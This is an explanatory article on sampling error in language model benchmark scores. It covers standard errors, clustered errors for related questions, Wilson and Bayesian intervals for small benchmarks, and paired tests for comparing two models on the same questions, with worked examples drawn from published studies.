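# Sampling error and standard errors in language model benchmark scores

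## What the standard error of a benchmark score measures

A benchmark for language models is a list of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers report a model's average score, such as 90% on a set of 500 questions. If the benchmark had contained a different 500 questions, equally suitable and about as hard, the same model might have scored 89% or 91.5%, because the mix of topics it handles well would have changed. The standard error estimates the typical size of such differences. Developers have often left it out. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic, Miller (2024) remarked that error bars were "noticeably absent" from question-and-answer benchmarks, and named the report on Meta's Llama 3 models as a recent exception.

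Miller treats the n questions of a benchmark as a random sample from a super-population, an imagined, unlimited set of similar questions. The quantity of interest is μ, the model's average score over that whole set, and the reported score is an estimate of μ. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to the paper, uses the term "question universe" for the super-population.

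Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. For this reason Miller splits the score s on a question into two parts:

s = x + e

Here x is the question's expected score, the average the model would get over infinitely many attempts at it, and e is the difference between the score on a particular attempt and x. If a model solves a problem 70% of the time, x is 0.7, and e is +0.3 when it succeeds and −0.7 when it fails. Over many attempts, e averages zero. When answers are scored as either right or wrong, the variance of e on a given question, σ², is x(1−x), which is 0.21 in this example.

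Because e averages zero whatever the question, the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add. For the mean of n independent questions this gives

Var(mean score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Var(x) is the variance of expected scores across questions. Dividing it by n gives the question-sampling error, which comes from the choice of questions in the benchmark. E[σ²] is the variance between attempts at the same question, averaged over questions, and dividing it by n gives the answer-sampling noise. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these two terms. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls them data noise and prediction noise. Repeated attempts at each question reduce only the answer-sampling noise. Miller calls Var(x) "immutable" because it is a property of the super-population, so the way to reduce its contribution to the error of a single score is to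 ask more questions.

A benchmark score has sampling error even if the model always gives the same answer to a given question. In an example adapted from Wang, a model answers 100 true-or-false questions, gets 50 right, and would get the same 50 right on every further run. If each question had an even chance of being one that the model gets right, the number of correct answers would still have a standard deviation of five from one set of 100 questions to the next. Rerunning the model on the same questions would never reveal this variation.

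When each question gets one attempt scored right or wrong, the variance between questions, Var(x), and the variance from answer sampling always add up to μ(1−μ). Suppose two models both score 90%. The first is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, so Var(x) is 0.09 and the answer-sampling variance is zero. The second has a 90% chance of being right on every question, so Var(x) is zero and the answer-sampling variance is 0.09. Their standard errors are the same, although changing the questions would affect only the first model's expected score.

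Real models fall somewhere between. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, five times per problem under each of two prompts. For the median model, differences between problems made up about three quarters of the variance of a single-run score. About 80% of problems had the same result on all five runs. They do not generalize from these results because they ran the models at a fairly low randomness setting and the problem set had few items of medium difficulty, both of which reduce answer-sampling noise.

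### From the scores to an interval

Nobody can inspect the super-population, so the evaluator has to estimate the error from the n scores in hand. The central limit theorem is what makes this possible. In plain words: if one could draw a large set of independent questions again and again and average the scores each time, the averages would form a bell-shaped curve centered on μ. This holds whatever the distribution of the individual scores, provided that their variance is finite. The standard deviation of that curve is the standard error, and the formula for it is

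SE = √(Var(s)/n), with Var(s) estimated as Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²/(n−1)

where s̄ is the average of the observed scores. When every score is 0 or 1 and the accuracy is p, this comes to

SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

apart from a negligible difference between n and n−1. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a model with 450 right answers out of 500, the standard error is 1.34 percentage points and the interval runs from 87.4% to 92.6%. The "95%" describes the method: over many sets of questions, intervals built in this way would contain μ about 95 times in a hundred. Miller suggests printing the standard error in parentheses beneath each score, along with the number of questions.

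The shorter formula is accurate only for right-or-wrong scoring. Miller points out that the Llama 3 report also applied it to benchmarks with partial credit, such as those that score the overlap between an answer and a reference text. For a given average, scores between 0 and 1 vary most when every score is either 0 or 1, so the formula makes intervals for partial-credit scores too wide. Some evaluators prefer the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed scores and records how much the average changes. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average over many questions.

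Both formulas work only when the questions are independent and there are a fairly large number of them. The next section covers benchmarks that don't meet these conditions because their questions are related or because they have only a few dozen.

### How wide the intervals are

For a given accuracy, the width of the interval depends only on the number of questions. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) reports 14,079 test questions, but the usual figure for the released set is 14,042, which *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh et al., 2024) lists. The difference has no visible effect on the interval. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics exercises, has 1,319 test problems, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K*.

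SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that require a model to fix real software bugs (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions (*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, 2026), and HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021). The last row of the table is for one year of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with two papers of 15 problems each.

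| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error at 90% accuracy | 95% interval at 90% accuracy | 95% interval at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.25 points | ±0.5 points | ±0.8 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.83 | ±1.6 | ±2.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.34 | ±2.6 | ±4.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.13 | ±4.2 | ±7.0 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 2.34 | ±4.6 | ±7.7 |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 5.48 | ±10.7 | ±17.9 |

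These figures come from the formula for right-or-wrong scoring, assuming one attempt per question and independent questions. The formula gives an impossible upper limit in the AIME row, where 90% plus 10.7 points is more than 100%. For a given number of questions, intervals are widest at 50% accuracy, where p(1−p) reaches its maximum of 0.25, compared with 0.09 at 90%.

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many. Narrowing the interval on SWE-bench Verified from ±2.6 points to ±1.3 would take 2,000 problems, and narrowing it to ±0.5 would take nearly 14,000, about the size of MMLU. Collecting that many verified software bugs would cost too much, although it is affordable for multiple-choice questions.

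Evaluators do not always run the full set of 500 problems. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI reports results on 484 because the other 16 do not run reliably on its infrastructure. It also notes that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Sonnet 3.7. For a score of 90%, the 95% confidence interval is ±2.7 points with 477 problems and ±2.6 with all 500. This difference hardly matters, but scores reported under the same benchmark name can come from slightly different tests.

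The benchmarks with the narrowest intervals in the table are no longer much use for ranking the best models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that frontier models now routinely exceed 90% on MMLU, and Klu's *GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K)*, a vendor's glossary entry, describes GSM8K as saturated for frontier comparisons as of October 2026. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) quotes a statistical definition from Akhtar and colleagues, who call a benchmark saturated when the top models have reached a ceiling and are statistically indistinguishable. Their saturation index divides the gap between top scores by the standard error of that gap, so a short benchmark can count as saturated when a longer one with the same gap would not.

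Published measurements of these intervals go back at least to June 2024, when Madaan and colleagues computed them for 210 checkpoints (saved stages of training) of ten small models they had trained. They used the same right-or-wrong formula, and bootstrapping gave consistent results. The average interval was ±0.7 points on MMLU and ±4.0 on HumanEval. It was only ±0.9 on GSM8K because the models solved only about 4% of the problems by the end of training, and p(1−p) is small when p is near 0 or 1. Such models are now far behind current ones, so the measurements are useful mainly as a check on the formula.

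### Nobody drew the questions at random

All of this assumes a random draw of questions that never took place. Students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing examination. HumanEval's problems were written specifically for the benchmark. GPQA Diamond is the subset of 448 questions that both expert annotators answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and filter them down to 500. It is unclear what population a standard error computed on such a collection could refer to. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own data. They took the most recent public problems, which makes their set a census of one time window, and they call the super-population interpretation "an idealisation".

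The objection is strongest when the evaluator wants to describe a definite population and the selection favors some parts of it. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) tests such a case by deliberately sampling responses that users had rejected at about twice the rate of other responses, then analyzing the sample as if it were random. This kind of bias does not shrink as the sample grows, but the standard error does, so the interval narrows around a wrong value. The paper quotes the statistician Xiao-Li Meng: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Its remedy is to sample at random, which an evaluator with a large pool of tasks can do because the evaluator decides which tasks to run. The interval then refers to that pool, with no need to imagine a population. Random sampling does not address how the pool itself was assembled.

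The standard error of a benchmark score depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February as AI 800-3, separates two targets. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected accuracy on the fixed questions of one benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its expected accuracy over the super-population of similar questions. Someone who cares only about benchmark accuracy doesn't need the questions to be a random sample, because those questions are the whole population.

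The two targets call for different standard errors. For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so Var(x) drops out of the variance, leaving only E[σ²]/n. The usual formula includes both terms, so its standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Its score on that benchmark is always 50%, with no sampling error, yet the usual formula gives it the same standard error as the proportion of heads in n fair coin flips.

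Keller and colleagues tested the distinction on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a shortened multilingual MMLU). *New Report*, NIST's summary of the study, shows the results for GPQA Diamond. Intervals from the usual formula were much wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy they were valid, and running each question more than once could narrow them. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

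The size of the discrepancy depends on the variance split. With the split that Zhou and colleagues found for their median model, the correct single-run interval for benchmark accuracy would be about half as wide as the usual one. An evaluator cannot compute it from a single run, because separating the two kinds of variance takes at least two attempts per question. Zhou and colleagues ran each of 99 problems five times, and they also show that treating a model's 495 runs as independent results gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for those 99 problems.

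The NIST study also tries a more ambitious method, the generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that is well established in other fields. It estimates a capability for each language model and a difficulty for each question, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. For generalized accuracy, this gave similar scores to the simpler methods, with narrower intervals. The method also revealed differences between benchmark tasks that the averages, and the right-or-wrong formula applied to them, would not have shown. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading small tables and one about spotting logical fallacies, but their answers to any given table question were more consistent, and the table questions differed more from one another. The method requires more assumptions about the data. NIST says that the gain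 in precision holds when the mixed model is "well specified", and that the method offers some means of checking whether it is. The mixed model does not answer the original objection, since it too treats the questions as draws from a wider population.

Wang thinks people rarely care about a fixed set of questions in itself. Exceptions include a driving-theory test with published questions, where the aim is to learn those questions, and a list of important open problems. Ye thinks the fixed set matters in more cases, including reports on a published benchmark and comparisons of two models on the same problems, but agrees that general questions about what a model can do usually concern the super-population. Wang's view seems closer to how people read the scores, since hardly anyone wants to know about 198 particular science questions for their own sake.

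The objection still applies, in a milder form, when a score is used to draw conclusions about other questions. The most defensible super-population is the set of questions that the same people would have produced with the same sources and filters. For GPQA Diamond, that means questions that experts get right and most non-experts get wrong, rather than graduate science as a whole. The standard error is a reasonable guide to how a score would change on a second benchmark made in the same way. How far it applies beyond that is a judgment about the benchmark that can't be derived from the formula.

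### Errors that no standard error covers

The standard error formula takes the scores as given, so it doesn't account for errors in the answer key, even when the questions are a random draw. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found material faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. That is 16% of the whole benchmark. Many had tests that required details the task never mentioned. In one, the tests imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a working fix would fail unless the model happened to use that name. The best score at the time was 80.9%, for which the usual 95% interval is ±3.4 points, much less than the share of faulty problems. GSM8K's answer key also had errors, and Klu notes that researchers released a corrected version in February 2025.

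Training on the test questions causes a different problem, because a model's accuracy on questions it has seen doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on similar questions it hasn't. In the same analysis, OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on the software's release notes. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Training on the test questions can even make the standard error from the usual formula smaller, because p(1−p) shrinks as accuracy rises from 50% toward 100%.

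The direct check is to write new questions, as in the thought experiment at the start of this section. The company Scale did this for GSM8K in May 2024, with a set called GSM1k. Another approach is to keep the questions secret. NIST announced a testing program in July 2026 that uses datasets model developers cannot see, as reported in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

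Finally, the questions may not test the skill that people take them to test. *Response drift across frontier large language models* criticizes MMLU for this, because a model only has to pick a listed option, while most users want it to write its own answer. With 14,042 questions, an evaluator can measure a model's multiple-choice accuracy to within half a point and still know rather little about how well it writes answers.

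## Related questions and small benchmarks

The simple formula for the standard error, √(Var(s)/n), assumes that questions are independent, but many benchmarks include related questions by design. DROP and RACE, which test reading comprehension, have several questions about each passage. MGSM consists of grade-school math problems translated into ten languages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong, and a model that can't solve a problem in French will often fail it in Swahili too. A second question about the same passage therefore adds less information than a question about a new passage, but the formula treats both as equally informative.

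### Clustered standard errors

Miller recommends the clustered standard error for such benchmarks, a technique from the social sciences for which he cites the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues. A cluster is a group of related questions, such as all those about one passage. The clusters still have to be independent of one another, but the questions within them don't. The formula is

SE_clustered = √(SE² + C), with C = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) / n²

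SE is the simple standard error and s̄ is the average score over all n questions. The sum in the cross-term C covers every pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster, counted in both orders. Each pair contributes the product of the two scores' deviations from s̄. The product is positive when both scores are above s̄ or both are below it, and negative when one is above and the other is below.

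If scores within a cluster are uncorrelated, the positive and negative products roughly cancel, and the result is the simple standard error. If they are perfectly correlated, so the model gets all of a cluster's questions right or all of them wrong, each cluster counts as a single observation. With m questions in every cluster, the standard error is then √m times the simple one, or 3.2 times for clusters of ten.

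Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. RACE-H is the high-school part of RACE. The last column of the table follows from the ratio. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so if the ratio is r, n related questions give the same standard error as n/r² independent ones.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Simple SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Worth in independent questions |
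|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 700 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H but is equivalent to far fewer independent questions. It has about 16 questions per passage, compared with three or four in RACE-H. Miller suggests that developers report the number of clusters (here, passages) alongside the number of questions.

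The MGSM row shows how much of the loss comes from the size of the clusters and how much from the correlation within them. Survey statisticians use a quantity called the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an average. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, applies it to language model benchmarks. For clusters of m questions with an average correlation of ρ between scores in the same cluster,

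design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

MGSM has 250 problems in ten languages, or 2,500 questions. The ratio of 1.88 gives a design effect of 1.88², or about 3.5, so the effective sample size is 2,500 / 3.5, or about 700. Solving 1 + 9ρ = 3.5 gives an average correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. This is well below the correlation of 1 expected from identical questions, but it still reduces the effective sample size by more than two thirds.

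More translations would add little to the benchmark's effective sample size. If the correlation stayed at 0.28, ten more languages would raise it from about 700 independent questions to about 790, and it could never exceed 250/0.28, or about 890, however many languages were added. Doubling the number of problems to 500, still in ten languages, would double it to about 1,400.

Repeated attempts at one question form a cluster too, so when Zhou and colleagues counted repeated runs as independent results, their intervals for new problems were too narrow. The clustered formula also works on the differences between two models' scores.

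Miller applies this reasoning to the Llama 3 report. He thinks its intervals for reading comprehension are probably too narrow, because the right-or-wrong formula ignores that questions share passages. The same formula makes the report's partial-credit intervals too wide. DROP is open to both errors, since it gives partial credit and has many questions per passage. The errors work in opposite directions but are unlikely to cancel. For DROP's 9,622 questions, the formula can't give a standard error above 0.51 points, while Miller measured a clustered standard error of 1.34 points.

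The correlation between related questions varies a great deal between benchmarks. Qiu estimated it at 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each mathematics problem from a template. He repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and recorded how much a small open model's score changed. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when each set used 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when it used ten variants of each of ten templates. The simple interval stayed about the same width, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

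SWE-bench Verified takes its 500 tasks from 12 software repositories. Across 129 public submissions, Qiu found a median correlation of 0.034 between tasks from the same repository. Because an average repository supplies about 42 tasks, even this small correlation gives a design effect of about 2.4, which makes the standard error about one and a half times what it would be if tasks were independent. This estimate is rough because the repositories differ greatly in size, and it is relevant only for drawing conclusions about other repositories.

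### Are MMLU's subjects clusters?

MMLU has the same issue on a larger scale, with about 246 questions in each of its 57 subjects. Models do better in some subjects than in others, so scores within a subject are correlated. Whether the standard error should be clustered depends on what would change in a second benchmark of the same kind. If its makers kept the 57 subjects and wrote new questions for each, the differences between subjects would add no sampling error, and the simple interval would, if anything, be slightly too wide because it includes them. If they chose 57 other subjects, the subjects would be clusters. With the correlation Qiu found for repositories, the 95% interval at 90% accuracy would grow from ±0.5 points to about ±1.5.

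Qiu demonstrated the distinction on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that fall into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. The simple intervals contained the true value 58% of the time when each draw took all its problems from 12 of these combinations, and 99% of the time when every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulties. The problems and their correlations were the same in both tests, and only the method of drawing them differed.

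Treating MMLU's 57 subjects as fixed seems the better choice, because nobody picked them at random from a longer list and a new edition would presumably keep most of them. Miller does not include MMLU among his examples of benchmarks that need the adjustment. With the subjects fixed, the narrow interval applies to accuracy on this mix of subjects. Someone who reads the score as a measure of general academic knowledge needs the wider interval.

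In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) take the stricter view that each distinct sub-task in a benchmark should be analyzed separately, because questions from different sub-tasks do not come from the same distribution. This treats a large benchmark as a collection of small ones.

### A few dozen questions

Small benchmarks have become more common because good questions are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention a set of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to annotate, and a benchmark of 75 machine-learning competitions. The central limit theorem (CLT) does not specify how many questions are enough.

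They tested this by simulation, drawing 100 values for a model's true accuracy, with every value between 0% and 100% equally likely. For each value, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Since they knew the true accuracy, they could count how often an interval contained it. At 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should have. Coverage was lower on smaller benchmarks.

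The bootstrap did not solve the problem. Bowyer and colleagues drew n scores with replacement from the n observed scores, repeated this 10,000 times, and took the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. This imitates drawing new questions, but it can only reuse observed scores, and a small sample may lack the rare failures that a larger one would contain. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran separate simulations for evaluations with fewer than 100 items and also warned against bootstrap intervals. Miller finds the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages over many questions, so there seems to be little reason to use it for plain averages at any sample size.

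The problem is clearest when a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, because p(1−p) is then zero and the simple interval runs from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap gives the same result, because every resample consists of 20 correct answers. The t-distribution, the usual textbook correction for small samples, doesn't help either, because it replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier but the standard error is still zero. Bowyer and colleagues found such zero-width intervals, and others that extended below 0% or above 100%, in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question AIME exam.

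### Wilson and Bayesian intervals

The simple interval fails here because it estimates the standard error from the observed accuracy. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, instead uses a separate standard error for each possible true accuracy. It includes every possible true accuracy whose distance from the observed score is at most 1.96 times its standard error.

Take the 20 correct answers again. If the true accuracy were 90%, the standard error would be 6.7 points, and a score of 100% would be 1.5 standard errors away, so 90% belongs in the interval. If it were 80%, the standard error would be 8.9 points and the score would be 2.2 standard errors away, so 80% does not. The boundary is at 83.9%, and the interval runs from there to 100%. In general, with z = 1.96 and an observed accuracy of p,

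center = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval is centered on the score the model would have had if it had answered about four extra questions and gotten half of them right. This shifts the interval toward 50%, by a lot for a benchmark of 20 questions and hardly at all for one of 500.

| Correct answers | Simple 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
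|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| 27 of 30 | 79.3% to 100.7% | 74.4% to 96.5% |
| 90 of 100 | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 450 of 500 | 87.4% to 92.6% | 87.1% to 92.3% |

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes about the accuracy before seeing any results. They use a uniform prior, which makes every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally likely. After k right answers out of n, Bayes' rule turns this prior into a posterior, the distribution Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval is the middle 95% of the posterior. For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 99.9%, almost the same as Wilson's. The Bayesian interval has a more direct interpretation, because the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside it, given the prior.

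Standard software computes both intervals in a line or two of code. It also offers the Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage at any sample size, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary. For a score of 20 out of 20, its lower bound is 83.2%.

### How serious is the error?

Bowyer and colleagues disagree with Miller less than their paper's title suggests. They accept the simple formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions, and Miller assumes a large number of questions when arguing for it. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a cutoff because the number needed depends on the circumstances. Wang comments briefly that with 100 questions the errors are significant only in the tails.

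If "the tails" means accuracies near 0% or 100%, exact calculation supports Wang. With 100 independent questions, the simple 95% interval has 94.3% coverage when the true accuracy is 50%, but only 87.7% when it is 95%. The Wilson interval has 94.3% and 96.6% coverage at those accuracies. The simple interval's low coverage at high accuracies is a problem because developers still report scores on benchmarks that their models have nearly solved.

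The 92.5% figure also depends on how Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies. When all accuracies are equally likely, so are all scores from 0 to 100 right answers. The model therefore gets everything right or everything wrong in 2 of every 101 simulated benchmarks, and in those cases the simple interval has zero width and misses the true accuracy. Without them, coverage would be about 94%, so 92.5% understates the interval's coverage for a model of middling ability.

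The uniform distribution used to generate the accuracies also favors the Bayesian interval, which uses the same distribution as its prior, so the interval's average coverage in the main simulation was bound to be right. Bowyer and colleagues checked for this by drawing accuracies from distributions concentrated around 17%, 50% and 83%, while keeping the uniform prior for the interval, and by fixing the accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95%. With the concentrated distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small benchmarks, but this soon improved with more questions. Their coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the simple intervals.

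These checks don't change the practical advice. At 100 questions the simple interval is often good enough, but the Wilson interval takes no more work and avoids the worst failures. Ignoring clusters can be a much bigger mistake, as the threefold difference on DROP shows.

### Few clusters

Bowyer and colleagues simulated small benchmarks with related questions and found that Miller's clustered intervals contained the true score less often than they should. The number of clusters matters as well as the number of questions, because the formula estimates from the data how much clusters differ. With a single cluster, it gives a standard error of exactly zero, since the deviations from the average add up to zero.

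Qiu measured how the number of clusters affects interval coverage, using real results and a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. For 100 GSM-Symbolic problems, nominal 95% intervals had 97% coverage with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. For 40 SWE-bench tasks, coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one.

His solution is to estimate the correlation from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and multiply the width of the simple interval by the square root of the design effect. For ten variants of ten templates, this raised the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the actual 9.2. Coverage on the benchmarks with few clusters rose to between 93% and 98%. The method worked less well for the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage fell as low as 76%. The correlation also differs between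 models, so a value estimated from earlier submissions is more accurate for a typical new model than for an unusual one.

Hierarchical Bayesian models handle small samples and related questions in a single analysis. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, such a model was the only method with the right coverage at every size, although it had the advantage of matching the way they generated the data. HiBayES, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a general framework for these models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a multilevel regression with partial pooling, in which the estimate for each group of questions draws on results from the other groups, especially when the group is small. A model that got five out of five right on one task would receive an estimate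 below 100% if it had failed some questions on similar tasks.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticize HiBayES for using non-informative priors, which exclude what an evaluator already knows. This matters most when there are few clusters, because five or ten provide little information about how much clusters vary in general. The width of the interval then depends heavily on the variation assumed in the prior. Earlier results on the same benchmark, which Qiu uses to estimate the correlation, could provide a better-founded prior.

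## Comparing two models on the same questions

The difference between two models' scores on the same questions can be well established even when their confidence intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as many readers do, can mislead. Suppose model A gets 83% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions and model B gets 80% on the same questions. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 80.7% to 85.3% for A and from 77.5% to 82.5% for B. Whether chance could plausibly explain the difference depends on which questions each model got right.

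Checking whether two scores' 95% confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test, even for independent scores. If both scores have the same standard error, the intervals separate only when the gap between the scores exceeds 3.92 standard errors. A proper test of the difference requires a gap of only 2.77.

Some charts have error bars that show one standard error on each side instead of a 95% interval, which can lead readers to the opposite mistake. On such a chart, A's bar would extend down to 81.8% and B's up to 81.3%, leaving a clear gap. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a newsletter post, warns that people treat such a gap as near-certain proof of a difference, and advises them to mentally double the width of the bars. If two models are equally good and their scores are independent, the bars will not touch about 16% of the time.

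### The paired standard error

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is

SE_unpaired = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Dividing the gap by this standard error gives a z-score. By convention, the gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the models were equally good, this would happen in 5% of repeated samples. Miller notes that the test works even if two developers used different random subsets of a benchmark's questions.

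When both models answer the same questions, they share some of their luck. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard geometry problems, both scores fall and the gap between them may hardly change. The unpaired formula ignores this. The paired formula starts from the difference on each question, dᵢ = s_A,i − s_B,i, and treats those differences as the data:

SE_paired = √(Var(d)/n), with Var(d) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2Cov(s_A, s_B)

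Without the covariance term, this would be the unpaired formula. When the models tend to score low on the same questions, the covariance is positive and the standard error is smaller. This reduces only the question-sampling error. The answer-sampling noise of both models remains, because each model's random variation between attempts is independent of the other's.

If the two scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of r across questions, the paired variance is (1 − r) times the unpaired one, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the variance. Miller illustrates this with two models that have a correlation of 0.5 and a variance of 1/12 each, but mistakenly gives the paired variance as 1/9, when the formula gives 1/12.

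Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired test would need a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53. The ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 across pairs.

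### A worked example

For the two models with 83% and 80%, suppose the 1,000 questions divide up like this:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 750 | 80 | 830 |
| A wrong | 50 | 120 | 170 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The standard errors are 1.19 points for A and 1.26 for B. The unpaired standard error of the difference is √(1.19² + 1.26²), or 1.74 points, so z is 3/1.74 = 1.7. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to +6.4 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not significant in the unpaired test.

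For the paired test, d is +1 on 80 questions, −1 on 50 and 0 on the other 870. Its mean is 0.03 and its variance is 0.13 − 0.03² = 0.1291. The paired standard error is √(0.1291/1,000), or 1.14 points. This gives a z of 2.6 and an interval from +0.8 to +5.2 points. The probability of a gap at least this large if the models were equally good (the p-value) is about 0.008, so the difference is significant.

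The covariance accounts for the whole difference between the unpaired and paired variances. If the models' successes were independent, both would be right on about 0.83 × 0.80 × 1,000 = 664 questions. They were both right on 750, so the covariance is 0.750 − 0.664 = 0.086 and the correlation is 0.57. Subtracting twice the covariance from the unpaired variance of 0.3011 gives 0.1291, as before.

### Counting the disagreements

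An older method gives almost the same answer with less arithmetic. The sign test, which statisticians also call McNemar's test when scores are right or wrong, uses only the questions on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin flip. Out of 130 flips, A would win 65 on average, with a standard deviation of √130/2, or 5.7. A won 80, which is 2.6 standard deviations above the average. In general,

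z = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses)

and here that is 30/√130 = 2.63, compared with 2.64 from the paired standard error. Wang shows algebraically why they agree. The sign test takes the variance of d to be the share of questions with a disagreement, 0.13, while the paired formula also subtracts the squared gap, 0.0009, which is negligible unless the gap is large. Resampling questions with the bootstrap leads to the same result.

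The formula also shows that the strength of the evidence depends on the number of disagreements as well as the size of the gap. If a model wins ten disagreements and loses none, the p-value is 0.002, which is strong evidence in its favor. If it wins 55 and loses 45, it is still ahead by ten questions, but the p-value is 0.37.

When two models disagree on only a few questions, calculating the coin-flip probabilities exactly is safer. Suppose one model solves every AIME problem that another solves, plus five more of the 30. The gap is almost 17 points, and the paired formula gives a z of 2.4, which appears significant. But the chance that five fair coin flips all come out the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, so the exact test does not reach the 5% level. The choice of test can also matter on large benchmarks when the result is borderline. Kotawala compared gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on the 10,042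 questions of HellaSwag, where they were 0.46 points apart. The approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054. These values are so close that which side of 0.05 they fall on is a poor basis for a decision.

The sign test ignores the size of each difference, so it is less suitable for benchmarks with partial credit. The paired standard error works for any kind of score.

### Galleon and Dreadnought

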